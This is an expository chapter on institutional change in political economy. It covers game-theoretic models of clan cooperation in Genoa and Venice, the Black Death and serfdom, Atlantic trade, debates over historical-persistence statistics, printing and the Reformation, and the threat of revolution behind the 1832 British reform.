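A repeated game shows how this works. Suppose two clans govern a city together. In each round, both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. A clan that cheats while the other cooperates receives 5. Once either has cheated, both cheat for ever. Each clan multiplies the next round's payoff by a weight δ between 0 and 1, the following round's by δ², and so on. Cooperating for ever is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

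3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

A clan with a weight of 0.6 cooperates because it expects 7.5 from cooperating and 6.5 from cheating. Suppose peace makes the city richer, so that seizing it now brings 7 instead of 5. The threshold rises to 4/6, or about 0.67. The same clan now expects 8.5 from cheating, so it attacks, even though no outside shock has occurred.

A gradual cause can produce a sudden breakdown. For this clan, cheating becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds 6. If the prize starts at 5 and grows by 0.1 a year, the city has ten years of peace and then a war in the eleventh.

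A weakened institution is also more vulnerable to shocks. If a bad harvest makes the clans less patient and lowers δ from 0.6 to 0.55, cooperation survives when the prize is 5 but fails when it is 5.5, because the larger prize raises the threshold to 0.56.

The example assumes that the clans do not see the breakdown coming. If both knew in which round cooperation would end, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, or in any earlier round, and cooperation would collapse at once. Greif and Laitin think people often miss such changes because they have limited attention and cannot observe everything that matters, so they rely on the old rule as the best guide to what others will do.

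Success does not have to undermine cooperation. Its effect depends on whether the gains from peace go to the clans that keep it or to a clan that breaks it. If each clan's reward for cooperating rises from 3 to 4 while the prize for breaking the peace rises from 5 to 7, the threshold stays at (7 − 4)/(7 − 1) = 0.5.

### Genoa and Venice

Greif and Laitin compare two medieval trading cities that grew rich while powerful clans governed them. In Genoa, the clans shared power from about 1096 through elected consuls, and the two main clans kept the peace because each feared the other's strength. As trade made the city more valuable, the clans fortified their neighbourhoods, gathered paid followers and taught their members to avenge insults to the family.

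From 1154, Emperor Frederick Barbarossa's attempts to regain control of northern Italy gave Genoa's clans a reason to stay united. When civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, a long civil war began in Genoa. The clans had kept the peace before 1154 without an imperial threat, but by 1164 they were better armed and had more to fight over.

In 1194 the clans agreed, under pressure from a later emperor, to hire an outsider called a podestà to govern for a year. He brought his own soldiers and would help defend the other clans if one tried to seize power. The threat was credible because the city paid him at the end of his term, and a clan that had taken over would have had no reason to pay. This restored order for a time, but the clans still expected to need their strength one day, so they continued to arm. Families formed larger alliances, the followers the clans had recruited among commoners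 became a political force of their own, and the system eventually collapsed.

Venice's clans had also fought for centuries over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. From the eleventh century, they limited the Doge's powers and divided offices and trading profits among all the important clans. To choose a Doge, they drew a committee of 30 by lot from the Great Council, then held nine more rounds of lots and delegation. No committee could include two members of one family. A clan gained little by arming itself, because it received its share anyway and the others would unite against any clan that tried to take over. As the city grew richer, each clan had more to lose if the system fell.

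Cordes, Elsner and colleagues likewise argue in *The collapse of cooperation* that institutions may collapse because of their own economic success. Venice shows that this depends on the rules for sharing the gains. But the comparison cannot rule out older causes. Greif and Laitin think Venice's clans were probably more equal to begin with, which may have made it easier to agree on fair rules and to keep them.

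Greif and Laitin's second comparison, between Nigeria and Estonia, is easier to test because it includes a prediction. In Nigeria, ethnic groups can gain a share of federal oil revenue by winning a state of their own, so politicians and voters have reason to stress ethnic differences. The country's three regions of 1960 had become 36 states by 1996. In Estonia, by contrast, Greif and Laitin expected young Russian-speakers to assimilate because Estonians had higher status, and they expected the division between the two groups to lose political importance.

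Their theory also separates how beneficial an institution is from how secure it is, which Pierson's account of increasing returns tends to treat as the same thing. Public pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children to support them in old age. This leaves fewer workers for each pensioner, which makes the scheme a worse bargain. But pensioners also become a larger share of the electorate, so political support for the scheme can grow.

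### When policies undo themselves

Research on how policies shape later politics has mostly studied policies that build their own support. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argue that negative feedback, in which a policy undermines its own support, is probably common too. In 2015 they described three ways this can happen in a democracy. The policy may impose losses that organised groups did not expect. Politicians may turn voters against it by stressing what they lose from it, since people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Or new alternatives may appear that opponents can propose in its place.

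American health insurance illustrates all three. Rising medical costs burdened the employers who had accepted the system, and workers with good insurance began to fear losing it. In 2006, Massachusetts adopted a plan that combined subsidies with a requirement to have insurance, which gave Congress a model for its 2010 expansion of coverage.

The first two conditions were already present when President Clinton's plan failed in 1994, but the fear of loss protected the old system. The 2010 law avoided some of this resistance by leaving most employer insurance in place. This fits Jacobs and Weaver's view that whether negative feedback leads to change depends on other conditions.

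A policy can also destroy its own alternatives. Greif and Laitin cite the political scientist Jonah Levy's research on France, where the state took increasing control of the economy and weakened local business associations, the main alternative to state direction. By the 1980s state direction had become less attractive, but when the Socialists tried to revive local economies from below, they found no organised businesses to work with.

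Some policies provoke opposition much sooner. Patashnik notes in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that a policy can generate a backlash instead of support once it is in force. This difference in timing matters to reformers because a policy that survives its first few years may still be eroding the support it will need later.

### Internal and external causes

Scholars usually attribute sudden change to outside shocks and gradual change to causes within the institution. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski argues in *Explanations of Institutional Change* (2021) that where a cause comes from and how quickly it acts are separate questions. Combining the answers gives four possibilities, here with one example each.

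| Source of the cause | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the institution | Napoleon's conquests spread the keep-right rule | An autocratic neighbour slowly gains influence over a democracy |
| Inside the institution | Britain votes to leave the European Union | Genoa's clans arm against one another |

Scholars usually pair external causes with sudden change and internal causes with gradual change. Gerschewski (2021), in *Erosion or decay?*, calls gradual change from outside "erosion" and gradual change from inside "decay". Many scholars say democracies are "eroding" when the causes they describe are internal. He cites foreign autocratic influence as a clear case of erosion, but says systematic evidence for it is still lacking.

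Barzachka argues in *The case of Brexit* that Britain's departure from the European Union was a sudden change from within that needed no outside shock, and that most theories of change from within cannot fully explain it.

The table classifies causes, not the speed of the result. Genoa's clans armed over decades, but the peace broke down quickly. Genoa also had both kinds of cause, since the emperor's absence was external and the clans' growing strength was internal.

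Whether a cause counts as internal depends on where one draws the institution's borders. Gerschewski's test is whether the institution generated the cause. By that test, the 1932 peasant revolt in El Salvador was internal to the extent that the land laws had made the peasants poor, though it might seem external because they had no part in writing those laws.

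## Did the Black Death and Atlantic trade set countries on different paths?

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between 30 and 60 per cent of the population within about four years. It left fields, mills and ploughs intact, so workers became scarce relative to land. In western Europe, serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work for him, declined over the following generations. In eastern Europe it became stricter. Before the plague, eastern lords had offered good terms to attract settlers, so many peasants there had been freer than those in the west.

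Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this contrast in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) to argue that a shared shock can magnify small differences between countries. In their account, eastern lords in 1346 were slightly better organised than western ones and had somewhat larger estates, and eastern towns were smaller. These differences mattered little until labour became scarce. Western peasants could then bargain or leave, but eastern lords could stop their peasants from doing either. Each outcome reinforced itself. Western towns grew as free peasants moved in, which attracted more of them, while eastern towns stayed small because bound peasants could not move there. In Slater and Simmons's terms, the initial differences would be critical antecedents.

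This argument is easy to make in hindsight, since any two regions differ slightly in many ways. If the east had become free, historians could have explained this by the good terms its settlers enjoyed. The argument needs a reason, independent of the outcome, why towns and landlords' organisation mattered more than other differences.

### Why a shortage of workers can free them or bind them

Western lords also tried to restrict their workers after the plague. In England, a law of 1351 set wages at pre-plague levels and let courts punish workers who took more. Employers short of harvest workers often paid more anyway. The Crown crushed a great peasant revolt in 1381, but English serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500.

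The usual explanation is that labour scarcity improves a worker's outside option, the best living he could make if he left. The economist Evsey Domar argued the opposite in 1970. Where land is free and people are few, peasants can farm for themselves, and nobody will work for a wage that leaves a landowner a profit, so a landowner who wants to live off other people's labour has to use force. *Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu 2020) quotes Domar's expectation of "a positive statistical correlation between free land and serfdom (or slavery)".

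*Contagious Coercion* (2023), a working paper on plagues and Baltic serfdom, recounts the historian Robert Brenner's 1976 objection that western Europe had lost a comparable share of its people, yet coercion declined there. Brenner thought the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western villagers had long managed common fields and defended their rights together. In much of the east, lords had organised the settlement of the land, and villagers were less used to acting as a group.

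Acemoglu and the economist Alexander Wolitzky reconciled the two effects of scarcity in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). A much simplified version of their model has one lord and one worker. The lord chooses how much effort e to demand and how much coercion g to use, and his profit is

e(P − u + g) − e² − g².

P is the price of what a unit of effort produces. The worker could earn u elsewhere, so the lord has to pay him u, less the amount g that he can take off by making escape dangerous. The last two terms are the costs of getting more effort and of employing guards. Coercion saves the lord g on every unit of effort, so it is worth more to him when the worker works harder. His profit is highest when e = 2g and P − u + g = 2e, which together give

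g = (P − u)/3.

A shortage of workers raises the price of output, P, because people produce less. This is Domar's effect. The shortage also raises the value of workers' outside option, u, because other employers are short of workers too. Coercion therefore increases only if P rises by more than u, which is also the result of the full model.

| | Price (P) | Outside option (u) | Coercion (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
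| Both regions before the plague | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| West after the plague | 13 | 9 | 1.33 |
| East after the plague | 13 | 5 | 2.67 |

In the model, two regions start with the same amount of coercion and differ only in how much a worker gains by running away. The same shock then increases coercion in one and reduces it in the other. In western Europe, a runaway could find work in a nearby town, so the model gives an independent reason to expect that towns mattered.

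### How long serfdom took to harden

Many of the laws that bound eastern peasants came long after the plague. A Polish law of 1496 sharply restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and another of 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week. Russia completed serfdom only with the law code of 1649, 297 years after the plague arrived there. It abolished serfdom 212 years later, in 1861. If the whole period from 1352 to 1649 were the juncture, its temporal leverage would be 212/297, or about 0.7, which is too low to meet Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture.

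The delay is also a problem for Domar's effect. The plague reduced demand for grain as well as the labor to grow it, and in much of Europe grain became cheaper in the late fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Prices rose in the sixteenth century, when western Europe's population had recovered and eastern estates were exporting rye through ports such as Danzig.

In *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, Dittmar and Bosshart found that cities in eastern and western Germany had developed similarly before the plague, even though the west was divided among more rulers. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the eastern cities fell by a third relative to their earlier trend and to the western cities. Self-government advanced in western cities but not in eastern ones. This is good evidence that the divergence began with the plague, because the east had not already been falling behind.

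These dates fit together if the plague first weakened eastern towns and lords tightened serfdom later, when higher grain prices made labour more valuable. In the model, u fell behind in the east long before P rose. The plague would then be the first of two shocks, and growing western demand for grain the second.

### Was the plague equally severe everywhere?

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument assumes that eastern and western Europe suffered much the same shock, which is doubtful. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues studied pollen preserved in lake beds and bogs, which shows how much land people were farming. They found that farming declined sharply after the plague in Scandinavia, France and south-western Germany, among other places, but held steady or grew in much of central and eastern Europe. The east may have kept serfdom partly because it lost fewer workers.

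Political scientists have developed this explanation and tested it in Germany, where the plague was generally worse in the west and south-west than in the east. They argue that a mild shortage of workers strengthens serfdom but a severe one breaks it. In a severe shortage, runaways have much more to gain, and a lord has to spend more on guarding each worker who remains. Lords also need to agree not to hire one another's runaways, and they are more tempted to break that agreement when their crops may rot in the fields.

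To test this, the researchers scored each place's exposure to the plague by adding up the death rates of recorded outbreaks, giving nearby outbreaks more weight. They then compared the electoral districts of the German Empire, which Prussia had united in 1871. Their controls included elevation, how urban each area was in 1300, and its distance from ports, rivers, the sea and medieval trading cities. They also looked at Nazi votes in towns and counties sixty years later. The table shows the differences associated with one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between an average place and one more exposed than five in six.

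| Outcome | Difference with more exposure |
|---|---|
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 10.6 to 14.1 percentage points lower |
| Inequality of landholding, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.042 to 0.061 lower |
| Disputed elections, 1871–1912 | 16 to 27 per cent fewer |
| Nazi vote, 1930 | 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points lower |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | 3.4 to 8.8 percentage points lower |

The Conservative Party of 1871 defended the privileges of the landed nobility, and landowners used intimidation to win votes for it. The researchers argue that voters were better able to ignore their landlords' wishes in districts where peasants had been free for longer.

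They also looked for evidence of the intermediate steps. In a sample of 325 towns, more exposed towns were more likely to introduce elections for offices such as mayor or councillor between 1300 and 1500, although this result weakened with controls. In early nineteenth-century Prussia, more exposed areas had relatively fewer large estates and fewer agricultural servants.

These intermediate steps make the study more convincing than a correlation across five centuries alone. But exposure to the plague fell roughly from west to east, and so did much else in Germany. German lords and settlers had colonised the east more recently, and most of it belonged to Prussia and was Protestant. The main results for 1871 held up when the researchers controlled for Prussia, the share of Catholics and pre-plague borders, but it is still hard to separate causes that follow the same geographic pattern.

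### Atlantic trade

Columbus reached America in 1492, and Vasco da Gama reached India by sailing round Africa in 1498. In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that the new routes changed politics in countries with both access to the Atlantic and an already limited monarchy. Merchants there grew rich outside royal control and used their wealth to demand secure property rights and further limits on the crown. Those changes helped the economy grow.

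England and Spain illustrate the argument. The Spanish crown ran its American trade through a single office in Seville and took a share of the silver, so the trade strengthened the king. English monarchs had less control over trade and needed Parliament's consent for most taxes. Many merchants in the new colonial trades sided with Parliament against Charles I in the civil war of the 1640s.

The three economists assembled data on 24 European countries and counted Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as Atlantic traders. They measured economic growth by the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000 inhabitants and by estimates of income per head. To measure political institutions, they scored the limits on each country's ruler from 1 (fewest) to 7 (most). The averages below weight countries by population.

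| | Atlantic traders | Other western Europe | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban share, 1500 | 10.1% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Urban share, 1800 | 19.8% | 16.9% | 7.0% |
| Income per head, 1500 (1990 dollars) | 721 | 851 | 507 |
| Income per head, 1820 (1990 dollars) | 1,322 | 1,095 | 720 |
| Limits on the ruler, 1500 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 1.46 |
| Limits on the ruler, 1700 | 1.83 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| Limits on the ruler, 1800 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 1.00 |

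Between 1500 and 1850, the urban share of the population rose by 14.4 percentage points to 24.5 per cent in the Atlantic trading countries, and by 5.6 points to 17 per cent in the rest of western Europe. Income per head rose by 83 per cent in the trading countries between 1500 and 1820, and by 29 per cent in the rest of western Europe.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether countries that were going to succeed anyway were also more likely to take up ocean trade. They replaced the list of trading countries with the length of each country's Atlantic coast relative to its area, which no government could easily choose, and found similar results. The trading countries had not been growing unusually fast before the sea routes opened. Atlantic ports also outgrew other European cities, while Mediterranean ports grew at about the same rate as inland ones, so being on a coast was not enough to produce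 faster growth.

Access to the Atlantic and limits on the crown mattered in combination. Britain and the Netherlands had both and grew fastest. Spain and Portugal had access but strong monarchies, and grew much less. Venice and Genoa had no absolute monarch but lacked easy access to the Atlantic, and they gained nothing from its trade. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the extra growth depends on the product of Atlantic trade and early limits on the crown, which is zero if either is zero.

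Economic historians had long doubted that overseas trade was large enough to explain Europe's growth. Stanley Engerman and Patrick O'Brien had calculated that profits from slavery and ocean trade added only modestly to European investment. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the profits were small compared with the whole economy, but argue that they were large enough to make merchants politically powerful. Their case therefore depends on political institutions having had a large effect on growth, which others dispute. In 2003, the economic historian Robert Allen concluded from a statistical model of several European countries that overseas trade contributed much to growth in north-western Europe, while representative government contributed almost nothing.

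The timing raises doubts as well. The Dutch rebelled against their Spanish king in 1568, nearly thirty years before their first ships reached Asia. At the time, Dutch merchants made much of their money in European waters, mainly by carrying grain from the Baltic. Atlantic trade may have enriched a merchant class that was already powerful. In the five trading countries as a group, the urban share of the population rose from 10.1 to 14.5 per cent between 1500 and 1700, while the average limits on their rulers hardly changed. But changes in Britain and the Netherlands would have had little effect on that average, because France and Spain had far more people.

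The evidence for the interaction also comes from very few countries. Besides ocean ports and rulers with limited power, Britain and the Netherlands shared other traits, such as Protestant majorities and plentiful fuel (coal in Britain, peat in the Netherlands). The three economists also concede that the early income figures are "no more than educated guesses".

### The problem of similar neighbours

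The German plague study belongs to what economists call the persistence literature, which traces differences between places to events centuries earlier. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) argues that chance can easily produce connections as strong as those many of these studies report, because neighbouring places resemble each other.

Suppose a country has 200 towns in four regions. For each region, one coin toss decides whether all its towns had a severe plague, and a separate toss decides whether they all vote conservative, so the two are unrelated. If the plague differed between regions, there is still a one in eight chance that its pattern will match the voting perfectly or be the exact opposite. A test that treats the 200 towns as independent observations will put this chance at practically zero, because it ignores that there are only four independent observations, one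 per region.

Real regions seldom have such sharp borders, but the problem is similar. Kelly generated pairs of unrelated artificial maps on which nearby points had similar values, then tested for a connection between the maps at 200 random points. A standard test should give a false positive about 5 per cent of the time. The rate was about 20 per cent when the similarity between points faded within a tenth of the map's width, and almost half when it faded within three tenths.

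Towns cluster, which makes the errors worse. Kelly repeated the exercise with the locations of German towns between the wars, letting the similarity fade over about 300 kilometres. Almost a quarter of the unrelated pairs then had a t-statistic above 5, well over the threshold of about 2 that researchers usually use to call a result significant. The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty.

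Kelly then re-examined 27 persistence studies from four leading economics journals, and only about a quarter of the results held up. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly later found that accounting for broad geographical trends in 25 studies typically shrank the estimated effects by more than half.

Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, defended the literature, including several of his own studies. He objected that Kelly had tested the first and simplest calculation in each paper, although later ones control for region and much else. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, for example, had found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were better educated. In the simplest calculation, artificial noise explained education better than Protestantism did 56 per cent of the time. With the full set of controls, this happened only 1 per cent of the time. Voth concluded that most of the results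 survive a fair test.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, answered this objection by starting from calculations with full controls. They took 30 studies, removed broad geographical patterns, and treated each map as a few large blocks instead of hundreds of separate places. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at 5 per cent, and 2 more at 10 per cent. The estimated effect of Protestantism on education fell by only about a sixth, but its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was 0.12. In a study of the later effects of serfdom, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.21.

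Conley and Kelly's test will miss many real effects, because most of the maps had four blocks, and with four blocks an estimate has to be 3.2 times its standard error to be significant at the 5 per cent level. They accept that the legacies of the past may be as strong as their proponents believe, but conclude that the available data cannot show whether they are.

Their paper appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. By then, some of Kelly's opponents were working on the same problem. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software to detect and correct an extreme form of it, in which values drift across the map without returning to a common average. Both sides thus accept that resemblance between neighbours can create false results, but they have not agreed on how many older findings it undermines.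 Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, in *Historical Persistence*, think the main open question is under what conditions the past persists or fades.

Conley and Kelly's 30 studies include neither the German plague study nor *The Rise of Europe*. The plague study looks vulnerable because its exposure score combines outbreaks over a wide area, which gives neighbouring districts similar values by design. Its additional checks allow for differences between regions. Voth would probably consider these checks sufficient, but Conley and Kelly probably would not. *The Rise of Europe* covers only 24 countries, but it compares growth before and after the sea routes opened, so a fixed difference between countries cannot by itself explain the change.

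### Shocks and the conditions before them

In both cases, the evidence that places diverged after a shock is stronger than the evidence that the effects lasted for centuries. German cities had developed similarly until the plague, and the Atlantic traders had not grown faster than their neighbours before 1500. The link between the plague and the Nazi vote, by contrast, depends on the kind of comparison that Kelly criticised.

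The role of antecedent conditions is harder to test, because the shock and the earlier difference may each have no visible effect alone. In the example of the two regions, coercion was 2 in both before the plague, so having towns seemed to make no difference. Coercion then fell by 0.67 in the west and rose by 0.67 in the east, so the plague's average effect was zero.

Researchers therefore have to choose the relevant difference for a reason other than the outcome and measure it before the shock. The division of Germany among rulers, which Dittmar and Bosshart study, and the limits on monarchs, which Acemoglu and colleagues study, both predate the shocks, although the second argument rests mostly on two countries. Neither difference was obviously small. A peasant who could flee to another ruler's territory, or a parliament that could refuse the king money, already had considerable power. The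 shocks may have magnified large political differences that had previously had little economic effect.

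## Have new technologies opened critical junctures in politics?

New technologies usually take decades to spread, whereas the Black Death crossed Europe in a few years. A technology can still open a critical juncture if it weakens whatever has kept an institution in place. It can do this mainly by changing who can fight, who can organise and spread ideas, or whose labour and money rulers need. The technology is at most a permissive condition, and political choices determine the outcome.

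| What changes | How the technology loosens constraints | What then selects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fight | Cannon break down the castles that protected nobles from kings | Whether an assembly controls the taxes that pay for the army |
| Who can organise and communicate | Presses let critics of the Church reach many towns cheaply | Whether citizens can force their rulers to adopt reforms |
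| Whose labour and capital rulers need | Factories gather workers in towns and enrich their owners | Whether the elite shares the vote or represses the protests |

Cannon made castles much less useful to rebellious nobles in the fifteenth century. French kings came to tax most of the country without a national assembly's consent to pay for a standing army. English kings still depended on Parliament for money, and Polish nobles kept their king weak. All three countries had cannon, so the weapon cannot explain why their institutions diverged.

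### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg invented Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz in about 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. The Church was one of the printers' best early customers and ordered indulgences, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade. But after Martin Luther attacked Church abuses in 1517, the press helped his side. By 1520, his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. Printers copied pamphlets from other towns, and people read them aloud to those who could not read.

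Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether European cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Printers went to large cities and bishops' seats, which were slower to leave the Church, so Rubin controlled for population, bishops, universities, political status and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, among other things. With these controls, cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600, with no clear difference in 1530. Without the controls, cities with a press appear, if anything, slightly less likely to have become Protestant.

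These controls could not capture everything, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outward from there because Gutenberg's associates kept the method of casting metal type secret, so distance affected a city's chance of getting a press. He argued that distance had no direct effect on a city's religion. Using only the differences in printing that distance predicted, he estimated that a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600.

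The press probably helped the Reformation, but it is hard to know how much weight to give these larger estimates of its effect. An alternative statistical model gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was slightly negative and not significant. Neighbouring cities are also about equally far from Mainz, so Kelly's objection to studies of historical persistence applies here too.

A printing press was not enough to make a city Protestant, since Italy took up printing early and stayed Catholic. Printing was also not strictly necessary for religious revolt. The Hussites defied the Church in Bohemia before Gutenberg, although their movement did not spread across Europe as Luther's did.

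### New laws in German cities

A city could become Protestant without changing how it was governed. *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl 2020) examines 239 German-speaking cities, 103 of which adopted a lasting "church ordinance". Besides regulating worship, these laws set up public schools that were free for the poor, moved hospitals and poor relief from the Church to the city, and required audits of public money.

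The pressure for these laws usually came from citizens whom the ruling families had kept out of power. Wittenberg's council passed the first ordinance in 1522, under popular pressure and against its prince's orders. In Augsburg, rioting artisans forced the council to abandon its religious neutrality. In Bautzen, by contrast, the Catholic bishop agreed to share the cathedral, and the city became Protestant without adopting an ordinance.

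Plague helped determine which cities changed. An outbreak could kill a quarter of a town, and leading citizens often fled, which discredited them. Cities that suffered outbreaks in the early 1500s were more likely to adopt an ordinance, even after Dittmar and Meisenzahl accounted for how often plague usually struck each city. Earlier outbreaks had also weakened city elites, but citizens did not yet have a programme of reform to demand.

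By 1800, cities with ordinances were 24 to 37 per cent larger than comparable cities without them. Protestantism without an ordinance made no measurable difference to city size. The result held among cities in the same principality, so it is less vulnerable than Rubin's to the problem of similar neighbours. It did not hold for the few cities that were already large in 1500.

The ordinances also created their own support, because the new schools trained the officials who ran the system. Dittmar and Meisenzahl found that cities with ordinances attracted and produced more of the people listed in a German biographical dictionary. The raw averages show this less clearly, because they rose roughly seventeenfold in both groups, from 1.4 people per city before 1520 to 23.5 afterwards in cities with ordinances, and from 0.3 to 5.5 in the others.

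### Who should run the telegraph?

A new means of communication has no established owner at first, so governments have to decide who may run it and on what terms. Starr argues in *The Creation of the Media* that these "constitutive choices" shaped modern communications as much as the inventions did. According to Heim's *Creation of the Media*, they include rules on free expression and privacy, the design and ownership of networks, and support for education and research.

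The United States built a large public postal service that carried newspapers at low rates. At one point the country had four times as many post offices per person as England or France, according to Christianity Today's review of Starr's book. Congress also paid for the country's first long-distance telegraph line, which opened in 1844. The Post Office ran the line for a time before Congress left the telegraph to private companies.

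European governments made different choices. France ran its telegraph as a state service. Britain began with private companies, but the Post Office took them over in 1870 and later acquired almost the whole telephone network, which the state owned until the 1980s.

Private ownership of the telegraph had political consequences. During the disputed American presidential election of 1876, Western Union, the leading telegraph company, revealed the contents of Democrats' telegrams to an ally of the Republican candidate. Newswatch's *In the Beginning* (2004) adds that Congress did not require telegraph and telephone companies to carry messages for every paying customer until 1910.

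Britain and the United States also organized radio differently. Britain gave the BBC a monopoly as a public service in the 1920s, and it had no domestic competitor in broadcasting until 1955. American radio developed mainly through private stations that sold advertising.

The United States also tended to stop the owner of one technology from controlling the next. CITP's *The Creation of the Media* (2004) gives three examples from Starr: the Post Office did not get the telegraph, Western Union did not get the telephone, and AT&T, the telephone company, had to stay out of radio. Each invention thus reopened the question of ownership but left ownership of the previous technology unchanged.

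These comparisons show that the technology allowed more than one form of ownership. They do not prove path dependence, because a constant cause, such as a lasting American distrust of state enterprise, could have produced private ownership each time. The large public postal service counts against that explanation. But Britain's purchase of its telegraph companies shows that a government could reverse an early choice after more than twenty years.

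### Factories and the vote

Industrialisation brought workers together in towns, where they could organise strikes and demonstrations. It also created rich manufacturers, many of whom had little say in parliaments that landowners dominated. Both groups had reason to demand political rights, but it is less obvious why elites would agree to share power.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when they fear a revolution and nobody would believe a smaller promise. The vote is more believable because it is harder to take back. Suppose protesters can threaten the government in only one year out of ten. If the government pays them a £10 subsidy in those years and cancels it when the danger passes, they get an average of £1 a year, compared with £10 a year if the vote lets them secure the subsidy every year.

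Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution systematically led to democratic reforms in nineteenth-century Europe. In Belgium, for example, a general strike in 1893 won the vote for all adult men, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes.

Other industrial workers were less successful. Prussia had large factories and a strong socialist movement, but until 1918 it weighted votes for its state parliament by the taxes people paid. In Russia, a general strike in 1905 forced the tsar to promise an elected parliament with real powers. In 1907, after the unrest had subsided, his government rewrote the electoral law to favour landowners. The vote was therefore not always a believable concession, since a ruler who still controlled the army could take much of it back.

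Countries could also extend the vote without many factories. France gave it to all adult men after the revolution of 1848, when most French people still lived in the countryside.

### Machines, riots and the British reform of 1832

Before 1832, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of parliament of their own. In March 1831, the House of Commons approved a reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The Whig prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election, which gave his party a solid majority. The House of Lords still rejected the bill. It passed only after riots in May 1832, when the king promised to appoint new lords if necessary.

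Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, examined why voters supported reform in the 1831 election. Farm labourers had begun the Swing riots in Kent in August 1830, and the unrest spread along the roads. Using records of 2,818 riots, Aidt and Franck counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared each count with the share of seats that pro-reform candidates won there. They controlled for how each constituency had voted in 1830.

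Constituencies near more riots moved further towards reform. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate. They also used travel time from the village where the unrest began to predict where riots would occur, much as Rubin had used distance from Mainz. This and another method gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole gain. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the gap between the simplest estimate and those based on travel time is a statistical artefact, because the riots' effect varied from place to place, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

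Reassuringly, nearby riots did not predict the 1830 election result, which came before most of the violence. But the study measures how voters reacted, and MPs may have had other reasons to support reform. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), by the same researchers, analyses the vote of March 1831. It finds that peaceful campaigning played an important part, and that violence had some influence on MPs if it occurred in towns but not in the countryside.

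The riots were partly a response to technology. Threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, replaced work that had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for these machines and matched them to 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one. They also found the link when they used heavy soil, which suited wheat, to predict where farmers would adopt the machines.

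Machines were still only one cause of the unrest. Only about 5 per cent of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record, though the sources probably missed machines in some of them. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed.

The 1832 reform gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants, and moved seats from tiny constituencies to industrial cities and the counties. It roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. The elite did not extend the vote to the labourers, who had threatened the old order and whom machines had made less necessary to their employers.

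### Slow inventions and short episodes

A technological revolution usually lasts too long to be a critical juncture. The threshing machine dates from 1786, 44 years before the Swing riots, and Luther published his criticisms 67 years after Gutenberg's invention. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match, so one has to ask why the forest was dry. The spread of a technology may create the conditions for a critical juncture over decades, while the period in which people choose new rules can be much shorter.

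Capoccia and Kelemen's measure of temporal leverage shows how much this distinction matters. The table covers the effects of the city ordinances up to 1800 and those of the British reform up to the next major extension of the vote, in 1867.

| | From invention to settlement | Leverage | Political episode alone | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German city ordinances | 1450–1555 | 2.3 | 1522–1555 | 7.4 |
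| British electoral reform | 1786–1832 | 0.8 | November 1830–June 1832 | 22 |

A researcher can raise the leverage by choosing a shorter episode, so one also needs evidence that the period was unusual. The German case has a fairly clear beginning and end. No city had passed such an ordinance before 1522, and few adopted one after 1555, when a peace settlement fixed the religious division of Germany. In Britain, a Whig government ended decades of mostly Tory rule in November 1830, and the one-vote majority shows how easily the bill could have failed. But its defeat might only have delayed reform if Ertman is wrong and pressure had been building since the eighteenth century.

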